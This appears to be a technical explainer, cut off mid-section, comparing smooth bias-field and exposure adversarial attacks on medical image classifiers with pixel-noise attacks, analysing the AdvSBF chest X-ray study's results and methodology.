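# Bias field and exposure attacks on medical image classifiers, compared with additive noise

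## What bias fields, exposure and adversarial attacks are

A bias field is a slow, smooth variation in brightness across a medical image, caused by the equipment, the operator or the patient's position rather than disease. In photographs, the same fault is called uneven exposure. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to an image, often too slight for a person to notice, that makes a neural network give a wrong answer. Most such attacks add noise, a small value chosen separately for each pixel. Two teams with four authors in common have built attacks that use uneven brightness instead. *Bias Field Poses a Threat to DNN-based X-ray Recognition* (Tian, Guo and colleagues, 2020) attacks networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. *Adversarial Exposure Attack on Diabetic Retinopathy Imagery* (Cheng, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2020) attacks networks that grade diabetic retinopathy, retinal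 damage caused by diabetes, from photographs of the back of the eye.

### Where uneven brightness comes from

A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner sends radio waves into the body inside a strong magnetic field and records the returning signal through antennas called coils. A coil is more sensitive to some places than to others, so the same tissue can look brighter in one part of the image than in another. In *Joint reconstruction and bias field correction for undersampled MR imaging*, Gaillochet, Tezcan and Konukoglu (2020) say that brightness usually varies by 10% to 20% across the scanned volume. They attribute this to coil sensitivity, the patient's anatomy and standing radio waves, which are difficult or impossible to control during a scan.

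Ganzetti, Wenderoth and Mantini (2015) report in *Quantitative Evaluation of Intensity Inhomogeneity Correction Methods for Structural MR Brain Images* that the main cause of bias fields in scanners with weaker magnets is unevenness in the magnet's own field. In stronger scanners, other effects dominate, some of which vary with the tissue. To imitate strong scanners, they drew smooth surfaces through control points 60 or 40 millimetres apart, in images with a resolution of one millimetre, so even an intricate bias field changes over centimetres. TorchIO's *RandomBiasField*, a software tool that adds artificial bias fields to scans, makes them from polynomials of only the third order by default.

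In X-ray imaging, the radiation itself is uneven. An X-ray tube fires electrons at a metal target, the anode, and the edge of the target absorbs part of the resulting beam on its own side. Radiographers call this the anode heel effect. *Evaluation of Non-Uniform Image Quality Caused by Anode Heel Effect* (Chou, 2021) shows it in an X-ray of a hand, where the fingers received more radiation than the wrist and came out darker. A second-order polynomial fitted to the background removed most of the slope in brightness. *Patient radiation dosimetry for fluoroscopically guided interventions* notes that flat-field correction, a standard step in current digital processing, largely removes the effect from the finished image, although the dose can still differ by about 35% between the two ends of a large beam.

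Retinal photographs are harder to light evenly, because light has to enter and leave the eye through the pupil. A traditional fundus camera, which photographs the back of the eye, projects a ring of light through the outer part of the pupil, and the light then spreads over the retina. *Contact-free trans-pars-planar illumination enables snapshot fundus camera for nonmydriatic wide field photography* explains that even lighting depends on careful adjustment of the ring's diameter and spread. Shen, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling and Enhancing Low-Quality Retinal Fundus Images*, describe how light also bounces between the inner surfaces of the roughly spherical eye and leaves shading in the picture. They add that stray light can enter through the gap between eye and camera. It brightens part of the picture and can also cause the automatic exposure to make the whole picture too dark or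 too bright. Zhang, Webers and Berendschot (2024), in *Computational single fundus image restoration techniques*, list more ordinary causes: the photographer's skill, the position of the head or eye, and poor design of the camera's light path.

### Multiplying and adding

Two simple formulas describe what happens to the pixels. In the multiplicative model,

observed image = true image × field,

where the field is a map of factors close to 1. Ganzetti and colleagues use this form for MRI, with a noise term added at the end. Zhang and colleagues use it for the retina, as slowly varying illumination times the reflectance of the tissue. The two attack papers adopt it as well: Tian's team calls the map a bias field and Cheng's team calls it an exposure map. In the additive model,

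observed image = true image + noise.

Three pixels show the difference, on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white).

| | Black pixel | Mid-grey pixel | Bright pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0 | 120 | 220 |
| Field of 1.1 (10% brighter) | 0 | 132 | 242 |
| Field of 0.9 (10% darker) | 0 | 108 | 198 |
| Noise step of +8 | 8 | 128 | 228 |
| Noise step of −8 | 0 (already at the floor) | 112 | 212 |

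A multiplicative change leaves black pixels black, however strong the field, so it cannot alter the black surround of a retinal photograph, where additive noise can still act. The bright pixel changes most, by 22 grey levels here. A noise attack with a budget of 8 levels could not make that change, yet a person might well find the brightened image more natural than the noisy one. The field brightens neighbouring pixels by almost the same factor, while noise can add 8 to one pixel and subtract 8 from the next. The noise budget is therefore a poor way to compare the two kinds of attack, because it measures only the largest change to any one pixel.

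A bias field multiplies pixel values, so it becomes additive on a logarithmic scale, where log(observed) = log(true) + log(field) for every pixel above zero. A field of 1.1 adds about 0.095 to the natural logarithm of each of these pixels, whatever its brightness. Tian and colleagues build their attack on this scale.

Neither formula is exact. Stray light adds to an image, so Shen and colleagues simulate a light leak by adding a blurred bright disc. Chou corrects the heel effect by subtracting the fitted curve, whereas the multiplicative model would require dividing by it. The multiplicative model is well established for MRI bias fields but is more of a convenient assumption for finished X-ray images.

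### How a gradient finds an adversarial example

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a network misclassify it. They found the change by maximizing the network's error. The same change could also fool a second network trained on a different part of the data.

Training uses a loss function, J, which measures how wrong the network's answer is. The gradient of J gives the direction in which to change each of the network's weights to make the loss smaller. To attack the network, the method keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, which shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would make the loss larger.

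Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, use a linear classifier to explain why tiny changes can be enough to alter a classifier's output. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If every pixel moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score changes by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels. The total change therefore grows with n, even though each pixel changes by only ε. For example, if an image has 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1, and every weight has a size of 0.01, shifting each pixel by one grey level (1/255) in the direction of its weight's sign moves the score by about 2. Shifts with random signs would typically move it by about 0.009, because the contributions mostly cancel.

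Goodfellow and colleagues argue that real networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same method to work. In one demonstration, they changed the output of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, with a shift equal to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

### The noise attacks that serve as baselines

Goodfellow's team named its recipe the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It takes a single step, the same size for every pixel:

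$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J)$$

Here x is the original image, x′ the altered one and ε the noise budget. The method takes little compute because it needs only one gradient, but it is crude, since the gradient at the starting point may poorly predict the loss a full step away.

The basic iterative method (BIM) fixes this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient at each one. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) changed each pixel by one grey level at each step, then clipped it to within ε of its original value. Tian's team calls this attack BIM, and Cheng's team calls it IFGSM, for iterative FGSM.

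The momentum version, MIFGSM, keeps a running total of the gradients so far, giving older ones less weight, and steps along the sign of that total. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* to steady the direction of the steps and keep the search from settling in a poor local maximum of the loss.

The translation-invariant (TI) versions are designed to produce a change that still works when the image shifts by a few pixels. Computing a gradient for every shifted copy would be slow. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (Dong, Pang and colleagues, 2019) shows that blurring the gradient of the unshifted image gives nearly the same result. The changes to neighbouring pixels then tend to have the same sign, so the noise comes in coarser patches, though each pixel still changes by the full step.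 Cheng and colleagues test this variant of all three methods above, under the names TIFGSM, TIIFGSM and TIMIFGSM.

Carlini and Wagner's attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), searches for the smallest change that still raises the loss, with no fixed budget. It subtracts a constant times J from the distance between x and x′ and minimizes the result. Tian and colleagues use the L2 version, which measures distance by the squared changes summed over all pixels, and also include a saliency map attack, which alters only a few pixels. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) still presents the gradient-sign family (FGSM, its iterative form and its momentum form) as typical attacks.

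### Access to the network, and how to score an attack

All these methods need the gradient, and therefore the network's weights. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the weights of the target network. An attacker without them can compute the altered image on a different network, called the surrogate, and try it on the target. This is called a transfer attack, and it is closer to what an outsider could do to a hospital's system.

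The success rate is the share of images that the network misclassifies under attack. It depends on which images a study counts. If the study includes images that the network already misclassified, the rate is above zero even without an attack.

White-box strength and transfer can pull apart. With a network called Inception v3 as the surrogate, Dong, Liao and colleagues measured these success rates on ordinary photographs:

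| Attack | White-box, on Inception v3 | Transfer, to Inception v4 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% |
| Iterative FGSM | 100% | 22.8% |
| MIFGSM | 100% | 48.8% |

They attribute this to overfitting, in which plain iteration tailors the change so closely to the surrogate that little of its effect carries over to another network. An attack that is weak on the surrogate is therefore not always weak on other networks. This matters for smooth attacks, whose makers accept some loss of strength on the surrogate.

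Two scores of image quality recur in the comparisons. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the altered image with the original. *Fundus Image Quality Assessment and Enhancement* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the product of the similarities in luminance, contrast and structure, each raised to a chosen power. Identical images score 1. BRISQUE scores an image without the original. It divides the image into small blocks, computes local statistics such as contrast, and compares them with statistics learned from typical and distorted pictures; a lower score means a more natural image. Li and colleagues caution that scores that need no original, when designed for everyday photographs, can miss a darkened retinal image.

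### Why researchers turned to brightness

Tian and colleagues motivate photometric attacks by stating that the noise in general-purpose attacks rarely occurs in X-ray images. Cheng and colleagues similarly state that additive noise is rare in daily life, and conclude that it cannot help to analyse real faults such as bad exposure. Neither team measured how often such noise occurs.

Taken literally, the complaint is too broad, since sensors do produce noise and Tian et al. themselves list noise as one of the two main faults of medical images. It is much more convincing when applied to the particular pattern that an attack computes. Random noise rarely aligns with a network's gradient, so a clinic is unlikely to encounter the harmful pattern unless somebody adds it deliberately. A network that fails on every image under BIM may still handle ordinary poor-quality scans well.

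Scanners and cameras produce smooth changes in brightness on their own. The attacker picks the most harmful change of this kind, so a successful attack shows that a harmful field exists, but not how often one would arise by accident. Cheng and colleagues also want the changes to look natural for a practical reason, because doctors or clinic staff would discard an obviously damaged photograph.

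## Why smoothness weakens an attack

A bias field is additive on a logarithmic scale, so an attacker could run any of the noise attacks on that scale without redesigning it. Tian and colleagues tried this, using steps like those of BIM to search for the field that raised the loss most while its logarithm stayed within a fixed limit. The field they found fooled ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, but it looked like noise rather than shading.

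If the logarithm of the factor at each pixel is limited to 0.1 in either direction, the factor can lie anywhere between about 0.90 and 1.11, and neighbouring pixels can be at opposite ends of that range. The gradient of the loss often changes sign from one pixel to the next, so the most harmful field often switches between brightening and darkening. Taking logarithms only gives bright areas more weight, because the gradient with respect to the logarithm of a pixel's value is the ordinary gradient times that value.

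An attacker who wants a realistic field has to limit its shape as well as its size. Tian and colleagues limit the shape with a polynomial, while Cheng and colleagues use an image pyramid. Either way, the attacker gives up control over individual pixels, and geometry gives a rough estimate of how much this weakens the attack.

### The part of the gradient that a smooth field can use

For a small change δ to an image x, the loss is close to a straight-line estimate:

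$$J(x+\delta) \approx J(x) + g \cdot \delta$$

Here g is the gradient. The attacker's gain is the inner product g · δ, which is each pixel's gradient multiplied by the change to that pixel, summed over all pixels.

Suppose the loss gradients at four neighbouring pixels are +3, −2, +2 and −1. Noise that changes each pixel by one unit, in the direction of its gradient, raises the loss by 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 8. Brightening all four pixels by one unit raises it by only 3 − 2 + 2 − 1 = 2. Both changes are the same size, but the smooth one has less effect because the positive and negative gradients partly cancel.

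The same holds for more flexible fields. Suppose the smooth fields have m independent settings, such as the coefficients of a polynomial. On the logarithmic scale they form an m-dimensional subspace S of the d-dimensional space of all possible changes, where d is the number of pixels. Split the gradient into a part that lies in S and a part at right angles to it. The part at right angles has an inner product of zero with every smooth field, so it contributes nothing. If the attacker may use a change of L2 norm ε (the square root of the summed squared changes), the largest possible gains are

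$$\varepsilon\,\|g\|_2 \ \text{ for noise, and } \ \varepsilon\,\|g_S\|_2 \ \text{ for a smooth field.}$$

If 1% of the gradient's squared length lies in S, the subspace of smooth fields, then to first order the best smooth field raises the loss a tenth as much as the best noise of equal norm, so it must be ten times as large to have the same effect.

### The subspace theorem

How much of the gradient lies among the smooth fields depends on the network. With no knowledge of the network, a reasonable first guess is that the gradient favours no direction, in which case an m-dimensional subspace holds about m/d of its squared length. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved what follows for the size of an attack. Let r\* be the smallest change, in L2 norm, that alters the network's answer, and let r\*<sub>S</sub> be the smallest such change within a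 random m-dimensional subspace. Then, with high probability,

$$\|r^*_S\|_2 \approx \sqrt{d/m}\;\|r^*\|_2$$

The proof is short for an affine classifier, which is a linear classifier with a constant added to each score. The boundary between two classes is then flat, and an image's distance from it is the gap between the two scores divided by the length of the difference between the two sets of weights. An attacker confined to S can use only the projection of that difference onto S, which is shorter, so the distance to the boundary is greater. A random subspace keeps m/d of a vector's squared length on average, and in high dimensions the fraction is rarely far from that average. The projection is therefore about √(m/d) times as long as the original vector, which increases the distance by a factor of about √(d/m).

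The theorem assumes that the subspace is chosen at random, without regard to the network or the image, and that the attacker finds the best change within it. The approximation improves as m grows, from loose for a single random direction to good for a few hundred.

Real networks have curved boundaries, and Fawzi and colleagues extend the result to curved boundaries that are smooth and have small curvature. They measure curvature by fitting the largest possible ball against the boundary on either side, with a larger ball meaning a flatter boundary. The curvature multiplied by the distance from the image to the boundary must not exceed roughly 0.2 × m/d. This condition applies to boundaries between pairs of classes, so sharp corners where three classes meet do not violate it, and classes whose boundaries are far away can be ignored. When the condition holds, the same √(d/m) rule applies with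 somewhat wider margins.

This is a demanding condition when m is a tiny fraction of d, and they did not measure the curvature directly, since that is hard in so many dimensions. They plotted two-dimensional slices through the boundaries of three networks, and the boundaries looked nearly flat away from the corners. Much better evidence for the rule comes from a direct test, in which they searched for the smallest fooling change in random subspaces, with 1,000 images per network. For two networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the measured factor exceeded √(d/m) by only 4% on average when m was a hundredth of d.

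Attack papers, however, usually fix a budget and count successes instead of reporting the smallest change that fools the model. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023), Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues tested the rule in that form. They attacked a ResNet50 on 10,000 ImageNet photographs with projected gradient descent (PGD), an iterative attack much like BIM, and drew a new random subspace for every image. For L2 budgets, the success rate depended almost entirely on ε√(m/d), so an attacker with a hundredth of the dimensions needs ten times the budget for the same success rate. They derive the same relation from a linear two-class model and note that theory in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) also predicts it.

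When the limit applied to the change in each pixel, the penalty was steeper, with success depending on ε × m/d. In those tests the attacker could alter only a random selection of pixels. An attacker who controls a tenth of the pixels has only a tenth as many contributions to add up, and the limit prevents any of them from being larger than before. A bias field can change every pixel, so this steeper penalty does not directly apply to it.

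### A worked example

A greyscale image of 224 × 224 pixels has d = 50,176. A full polynomial of degree 10 in two variables has 11 × 12 / 2 = 66 coefficients, so m = 66 and

$$\sqrt{50{,}176/66} \approx 27.6$$

If polynomial fields behaved like a random subspace, the smallest smooth change that fools the network would be about 27.6 times as large as the smallest unrestricted one. For an affine classifier with two classes, the exact bounds in Fawzi and colleagues' theorem put this factor between about 21 and 39, with probability above 94%. For a curved boundary, the range widens to about 19 to 57, with probability above 84%, and the curvature condition requires the ball's radius to be several thousand times the distance from the image to the boundary. In a colour image, noise can alter three values per pixel, so d triples. If the field treats all three alike, m stays at 66 and the factor rises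 to about 48.

The smooth attacker's one advantage is that people tolerate larger changes when they are smooth. On a scale from 0 to 1, a 10% field changes a mid-grey pixel by 0.05. Across a uniformly mid-grey 224 × 224 image, that change has an L2 norm of 0.05 × 224 = 11.2. Noise of 2/255 per pixel has a norm of 1.76. The field's change is 6.4 times as large, though a viewer might find either acceptable.

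That makes up only part of the factor of 27.6, leaving the smooth attacker short by a factor of about 4.3. If noise of 2/255 were just enough to fool the network, the matching smooth field would have to change mid-grey by about 43%, well beyond the 10% to 20% variation that Gaillochet and colleagues describe as usual in MRI. The comparison also favours the field by assuming a full 10% change at every pixel. A field that slopes evenly from 10% brighter on one side to 10% darker on the other has a norm of only about 6.5.

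This calculation is only an illustration. Polynomials are chosen for their smoothness, so they are not a random subspace, and a network may be unusually sensitive or insensitive to changes that vary slowly across the image. A change with a norm of 11 may also be too large for the linear approximation of the loss to be accurate.

### How sensitive networks are to slow changes

Every image is a sum of waves of brightness. Waves with few crests across the image have low frequencies, while fine detail and noise involve high frequencies. Along any straight line, a polynomial of degree 10 can switch between rising and falling at most nine times, so fields of this kind consist mainly of the lowest frequencies. The random-subspace estimate is accurate if the gradient is equally strong at all frequencies. It overstates how much smoothness weakens the attack if the network responds more to low frequencies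 than to high ones, and understates it if the reverse is true.

*Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) showed that attacks can succeed by altering only low frequencies. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, come closest to testing the worked example. They searched separate blocks of neighbouring frequencies for the smallest change that fooled the network. One comparison used the lowest 8 × 8 block of a 224 × 224 image, which has 64 wave patterns per colour channel, almost as many as the polynomial has coefficients. The random-subspace rule predicts that the smallest change will be the same size for every block of a given size. But a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet was fooled by a much smaller change at low frequencies than at high ones, so 27.6 is probably too high for such a network.

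On CIFAR-10, whose photographs are only 32 pixels wide, the distances were roughly even across frequencies, as the rule predicts. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trace the difference to the training data. When they swapped the low and high frequencies in the ImageNet pictures before training, the pattern of distances largely swapped too. When they removed the high frequencies from CIFAR-10 before training, the network became insensitive to changes at those frequencies. A network seems to be most easily fooled at the frequencies that help it tell the classes apart. If so, a network that relies on hazy patches across a lung might be more exposed to smooth fields than one that relies on tiny spots on a retina, but these experiments involved only digits and everyday photographs.

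*On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) tested the momentum attack MIFGSM on ImageNet classifiers, restricting the perturbation to low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies. Low frequencies always did best when the number of components was equal, but when the attacker had full access to an undefended network, the low-frequency attack was weaker than the unrestricted one. Even the narrowest band tested had 32 × 32 components, more than fifteen times as many as the polynomial has coefficients.

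They went further down on CIFAR-10, against a network trained on attacked images as a defence (adversarial training). Each pixel could change by up to 8/255.

| Lowest frequencies allowed | Share of all components | White-box success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 (no restriction) | 100% | 54.6% |
| 24 × 24 | 56% | 48.1% |
| 16 × 16 | 25% | 46.4% |
| 8 × 8 | 6.3% | 37.0% |
| 4 × 4 | 1.6% | 26.5% |

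The network misclassified 12.9% of images without any attack. The unrestricted attack therefore added about 42 percentage points of error, and the smoothest one about 14. The smoothest attack used a sixty-fourth of the components, so the √(m/d) rule for random subspaces would cut its effective budget to an eighth. If the added error shrank in proportion, it would be about 5 points. The smoothest attack lost most of its strength, but less than this estimate implies.

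Sharma and colleagues also found that their low-frequency changes were visible at 16/255, whereas they judged unrestricted noise of the same budget to be imperceptible. This gives some reason to doubt that people tolerate larger changes when they are smooth. However, their patterns vary much faster than a bias field, and a doctor may notice uneven shading without finding it suspicious. The factor of 6.4 in the worked example still depends on people accepting the change, even if they see it.

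Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, computed the share of the gradient's squared length in each frequency band, averaged over 1,000 images per dataset. This share sets the gain in the straight-line estimate. Ordinary ImageNet networks were sensitive to a wide range of frequencies, with a peak in the middle. The pattern varied with the network's design, with Inception v3 more sensitive to low frequencies and a vision transformer to middle and high ones. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 were most sensitive to high frequencies, and networks trained on photographs of house numbers to low ones.

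A peak in the middle does not necessarily contradict the finding that ImageNet networks are easiest to fool at low frequencies. The bands are rings, and rings at higher frequencies contain more waves, so a gradient of equal strength at every frequency would peak near the outermost complete ring. A peak in the middle therefore means that individual waves there carry more of the gradient than individual high-frequency waves do. It does not show how much the lowest-frequency waves carry.

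Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, added waves of different frequencies to test images, one at a time and always with the same L2 norm, and recorded the error rate. Ordinary networks were highly sensitive to waves at all but the lowest frequencies. On ImageNet the waves had a norm of 15.7, about the same as a 14% bias field on a mid-grey image, so the test covers changes of a realistic size. Brightening the whole image, the lowest-frequency change possible, reduced accuracy from 76.2% to 69.8% on average over five levels of severity.

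These results are compatible because the experiments tested different things. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues searched for the most harmful combination of slow waves and measured the smallest one that worked. Yin and colleagues added a large wave with a random sign, without searching. A smooth attack involves a search, like the first experiment, and a large change to the image, like the second. The search matters more, since an attacker has no reason to pick a field at random. On ImageNet-like data, smoothness therefore probably weakens an attack less than the random-subspace estimate implies, but it still weakens it.

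Training a network against noise attacks can make it more vulnerable to smooth changes. On every dataset Krishnamachari and colleagues tested, the adversarially trained networks were most sensitive to low frequencies. In tests by Yin and colleagues on CIFAR-10, simulated fog, which is mostly a low-frequency change, lowered accuracy by 6 percentage points for an ordinary network and 15 for an adversarially trained one. A hospital that trained its network to resist pixel noise could therefore leave it more exposed to uneven brightness.

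The effect of a change depends on more than its frequency, though. Yin and colleagues also trained a network on additive noise with the same average frequency content as their simulated fog. The network became more resistant to individual slow waves, but its accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. A bias field multiplies the image, so the change it makes follows the edges and textures already there, and tests with slow additive noise can only approximate its effect.

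## The bias field attack on chest X-rays

Tian and colleagues released their attack as a preprint in 2020 and published it at an IEEE conference on multimedia in July 2021. They call it the adversarial-smooth bias field attack (AdvSBF). Their first attempt produced noise-like fields, so they describe the whole field with one polynomial, which leaves the attacker a few dozen coefficients to adjust.

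### How AdvSBF builds a field

On the logarithmic scale, the attack adds a log-field to the image. At a pixel with horizontal position x and vertical position y, the log-field is

$$\hat{B}(x,y)=\sum_{p=D_0}^{D}\ \sum_{q=D_0}^{D-p} a_{pq}\,u^p v^q,\qquad (u,v)=T_\theta(x,y)$$

Here u and v are the pixel's coordinates after a transformation T. D is the highest degree, which Tian and colleagues set to 10, and D₀ is the lowest, normally 0. The attacker chooses the coefficients a. Suppose that T leaves the coordinates unchanged, x runs from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right, and the only nonzero coefficient is 0.1, for x. The log-field is then 0.1x, so the brightness factor rises from 0.905 on the left to 1.105 on the right. Higher powers add bends to this slope.

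T is a thin-plate spline, a smooth warp controlled by a grid of points laid over the image. The attacker moves these points, and the spline shifts everything between them with as little bending as possible. The warp changes only the coordinates that go into the polynomial, so the shading stretches in some places and compresses in others, while the ribs and lungs stay where they are.

The attack then looks for the coefficients and control points θ that maximize

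$$J(\hat{X}+\hat{B}(a,\theta),\,y)-\lambda_a\|a\|_1-\lambda_\theta\|\theta-\theta_0\|_1$$

J is the network's loss for the correct diagnosis y. In the formula, the input to J is the logarithm of the image, but the program presumably converts it back first, since the networks take ordinary images. The two subtracted terms are L1 penalties, which add up absolute values. One penalizes large coefficients, and the other penalizes moving the control points away from their starting grid θ₀. The weights λ set the strength of each penalty, but the paper gives no value for either.

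Tian and colleagues say that the first penalty keeps the field smooth by keeping it sparse, with most coefficients at zero. But a sparse field isn't necessarily smooth. The penalty is the same for a unit of x¹⁰ as for a unit of x, even though x¹⁰ is almost flat across the middle of the image but rises steeply at the edge. Most of the smoothness must come from the limit on D.

Like BIM, the attack follows only the sign of the gradient:

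$$a \leftarrow a+0.06\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_a),\qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta+0.06\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\theta)$$

The attack repeats this step ten times. Because the size of the gradient does not affect the size of the step, the penalty only determines whether a coefficient keeps moving away from zero. If moving away from zero raises the loss by more than it raises the penalty, the coefficient keeps taking full steps. Otherwise, it takes one step away from zero and returns on the next. The warp also starts late if the coefficients begin at zero, because warping a flat field does not change it. The control points then have no gradient until the second step.

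A coefficient that starts at zero can reach at most 0.6 in magnitude after ten steps of 0.06. This limit is loose, since a constant term of 0.6 would by itself brighten every pixel by 82%, and one of −0.6 would darken every pixel by 45%. The paper sets no other cap on the field's strength, so AdvSBF has no equivalent of a noise budget. Whether its fields stayed near the 10% to 20% variation usual in MRI depends on the penalty weights, which the paper does not report.

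### Success rates

The test data come from a public collection of 5,863 chest X-rays of children, each labelled as pneumonia or normal. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned three pretrained image classifiers on these X-rays. Their accuracies were 88.62% for ResNet50, 88.94% for MobileNet and 87.82% for DenseNet121. The five baseline attacks were FGSM, BIM, MIFGSM, Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack and the saliency map attack, with a noise budget of 0.1.

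With full access to each network, AdvSBF fooled it on 33.5% to 38.7% of the images, while most of the noise attacks reached 100%. From the subspace theorem, we would expect AdvSBF to be much weaker than the noise attacks, but the experiment cannot confirm the theorem's numbers because the two kinds of change were not matched in size.

The order reversed when Tian and colleagues computed the attacks on ResNet50 and tried the altered images on the other two networks.

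| Target network | AdvSBF | Best noise attack |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 7.57% (about 42 of 555) | 1.08% (about 6 of 555) |
| DenseNet121 | 14.05% (about 77 of 548) | 0.18% (about 1 of 548) |

The counts are reconstructed from the accuracies and success rates. The three accuracies correspond to 553, 555 and 548 correct answers out of 624, the size of the collection's standard test set. The success rates correspond to whole numbers of images when divided by the number that the target network classified correctly before the attack, so images that the network already misclassified do not seem to inflate the rates. The gap between AdvSBF and noise is far too wide to be due to chance.

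The transfer is modest in absolute terms, since the second network still classified at least 85 of every 100 altered X-rays correctly. But it is considerable relative to AdvSBF's own strength, as the success rate on MobileNet is about a fifth of the white-box rate on ResNet50, and the rate on DenseNet121 is close to two-fifths. In the paper's opening illustration, ResNet50 labels a normal X-ray as pneumonia and a pneumonia X-ray as normal. Tian and colleagues regard the second kind of error as worse because it could delay treatment.

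They also scored the altered images with BRISQUE and describe the realism of their attack as superior, but they give no BRISQUE score for the unaltered X-rays. Without one, a lower score for AdvSBF than for noise would show that AdvSBF rates better on a general-purpose quality measure, but not whether either attack's images resemble ordinary X-rays.

### What the ablation changes

Tian and colleagues then varied the attack's settings on ResNet50. They kept the highest degree D at 10 and raised D₀ from 0 to 3, which removes the lowest degrees from the polynomial. The success rate fell from 38.34% to 18.81%, or from about 212 images to 104. Removing the low degrees also made the fields less smooth, as Tian and colleagues observe from their sample images. The drop therefore doesn't show how much smoothness weakens the attack, and roughness can't be the only factor that affects the success rate.

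The paper's explanation is that the attacker has less freedom. This fits the subspace theorem, under which fewer independent settings mean a weaker attack. It is hard to say how much freedom the attacker lost, because the paper describes the change in three inconsistent ways. The printed sum starts both exponents at D₀. The printed formula for the number of coefficients, (D − D₀ + 1)(D − D₀ + 2)/2, would be right if only one exponent started there. The accompanying text refers to ignoring the lowest degrees, which might mean dropping only the terms whose exponents add up to less than D₀.

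| D₀ | Terms in the printed sum | Printed coefficient count | Terms left if only low total degrees go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66 | 66 | 66 |
| 1 | 45 | 55 | 65 |
| 2 | 28 | 45 | 63 |
| 3 | 15 | 36 | 60 |

The three versions agree only at D₀ = 0. If the program followed the printed sum, the attacker lost more than three-quarters of the coefficients, so a halved success rate is unsurprising. The 15 remaining terms all contain x³y³. With coordinates from −1 to 1, that product is only 1/64 at a point halfway from the centre to a corner, so the field could have little effect except near the corners.

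If the program instead dropped only the low total degrees, the attacker would have lost six of the 66 terms (the constant, the two linear slopes and the three quadratic terms), and those six would account for half of the attack's success. ResNet50 would then be most vulnerable to the broadest shading, which is also the kind that equipment is most likely to produce. The printed sum is the most explicit of the three descriptions, so the loss of free terms is the better guess. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of smoothness under any of these readings. That would require keeping the number of terms fixed and changing only their degrees.

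The BRISQUE score improved as D₀ rose, even though the fields became less smooth, so smoothness alone does not explain the score. Another plausible factor is how much the field changes the image, since a weaker field leaves more of the X-ray as it was.

In a second set of runs, Tian and colleagues varied the warp, using grids of 4 × 4, 8 × 8, 12 × 12 and 16 × 16 control points. They saw no clear difference in success, even though each point has two coordinates and the attacker therefore went from 32 adjustable numbers to 512. They suspect that the attack had already reached its upper limit. It is at least as likely that the warp contributes little and the polynomial accounts for nearly all of the attack's success, perhaps because the second penalty holds the control points close to their starting grid. A run with no warp would distinguish the two explanations.

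Small differences between settings are not very reliable in any case. The ablation's starting figure of 38.34% differs from the ResNet50 figure in the main comparison, although the settings appear to be the same. Both figures lie between 33.5% and 38.7%, so they differ by at most about five percentage points. That is too little to change the comparison with noise, but it could hide a real effect of the warp.

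### Where on the X-ray the field acts

To find out which parts of an altered X-ray cause the error, Tian and colleagues blend it with the original. A mask M, with a value for each pixel, decides how much of the altered image Xᵃ to use at each place:

$$\min_M\; \mathrm{DNN}_y\big(M\odot X^a+(1-M)\odot X\big)+0.05\,\|M\|_1+0.2\,\mathrm{TV}(M)$$

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The first term is the network's score for the correct diagnosis, which the mask is optimized to lower. The second keeps the mask small. The third, total variation, penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels and so keeps the mask in compact patches. After 150 steps of gradient descent, the mask marks a small area where the bias field causes most of the drop in the score.

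Tian and colleagues averaged the masks of 240 X-rays that fooled ResNet50. Individual masks tended to follow the positions of organs, and the average was strongest at the top and bottom of the image. The other networks gave similar results. They conclude that designers of future networks should account for how brightness varies across an X-ray.

However, the map reflects both where the network is sensitive and where the attack made large changes. High powers of x and y are small in the middle of the image and large near its edges, so a polynomial field tends to be strongest near the edges. The field also multiplies the image, so it changes bright tissue by more grey levels than dark lung. The shoulders and upper abdomen are bright and lie at the top and bottom of a chest X-ray. A network with equal sensitivity everywhere could therefore produce much the same map. Dividing the effect at each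 place by the size of the change there would help to separate the network's sensitivity from the strength of the attack.

The number 240 is also puzzling, because at the reported white-box rates the attack would succeed against ResNet50 on at most about 214 X-rays from the standard test set. Some of the X-rays used to make the map must therefore come from elsewhere, perhaps from the training images or from those that ResNet50 already misclassified.

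### Were the noise attacks set up to transfer?

The noise attacks succeed every time on ResNet50 but fool DenseNet121 on only one image in 548, which is suspiciously weak transfer. Dong, Liao and colleagues saw far more transfer on everyday photographs, even from plain iterative noise. Some gap is unsurprising because the two studies used different images, networks and perturbation budgets, but the software may also help explain it.

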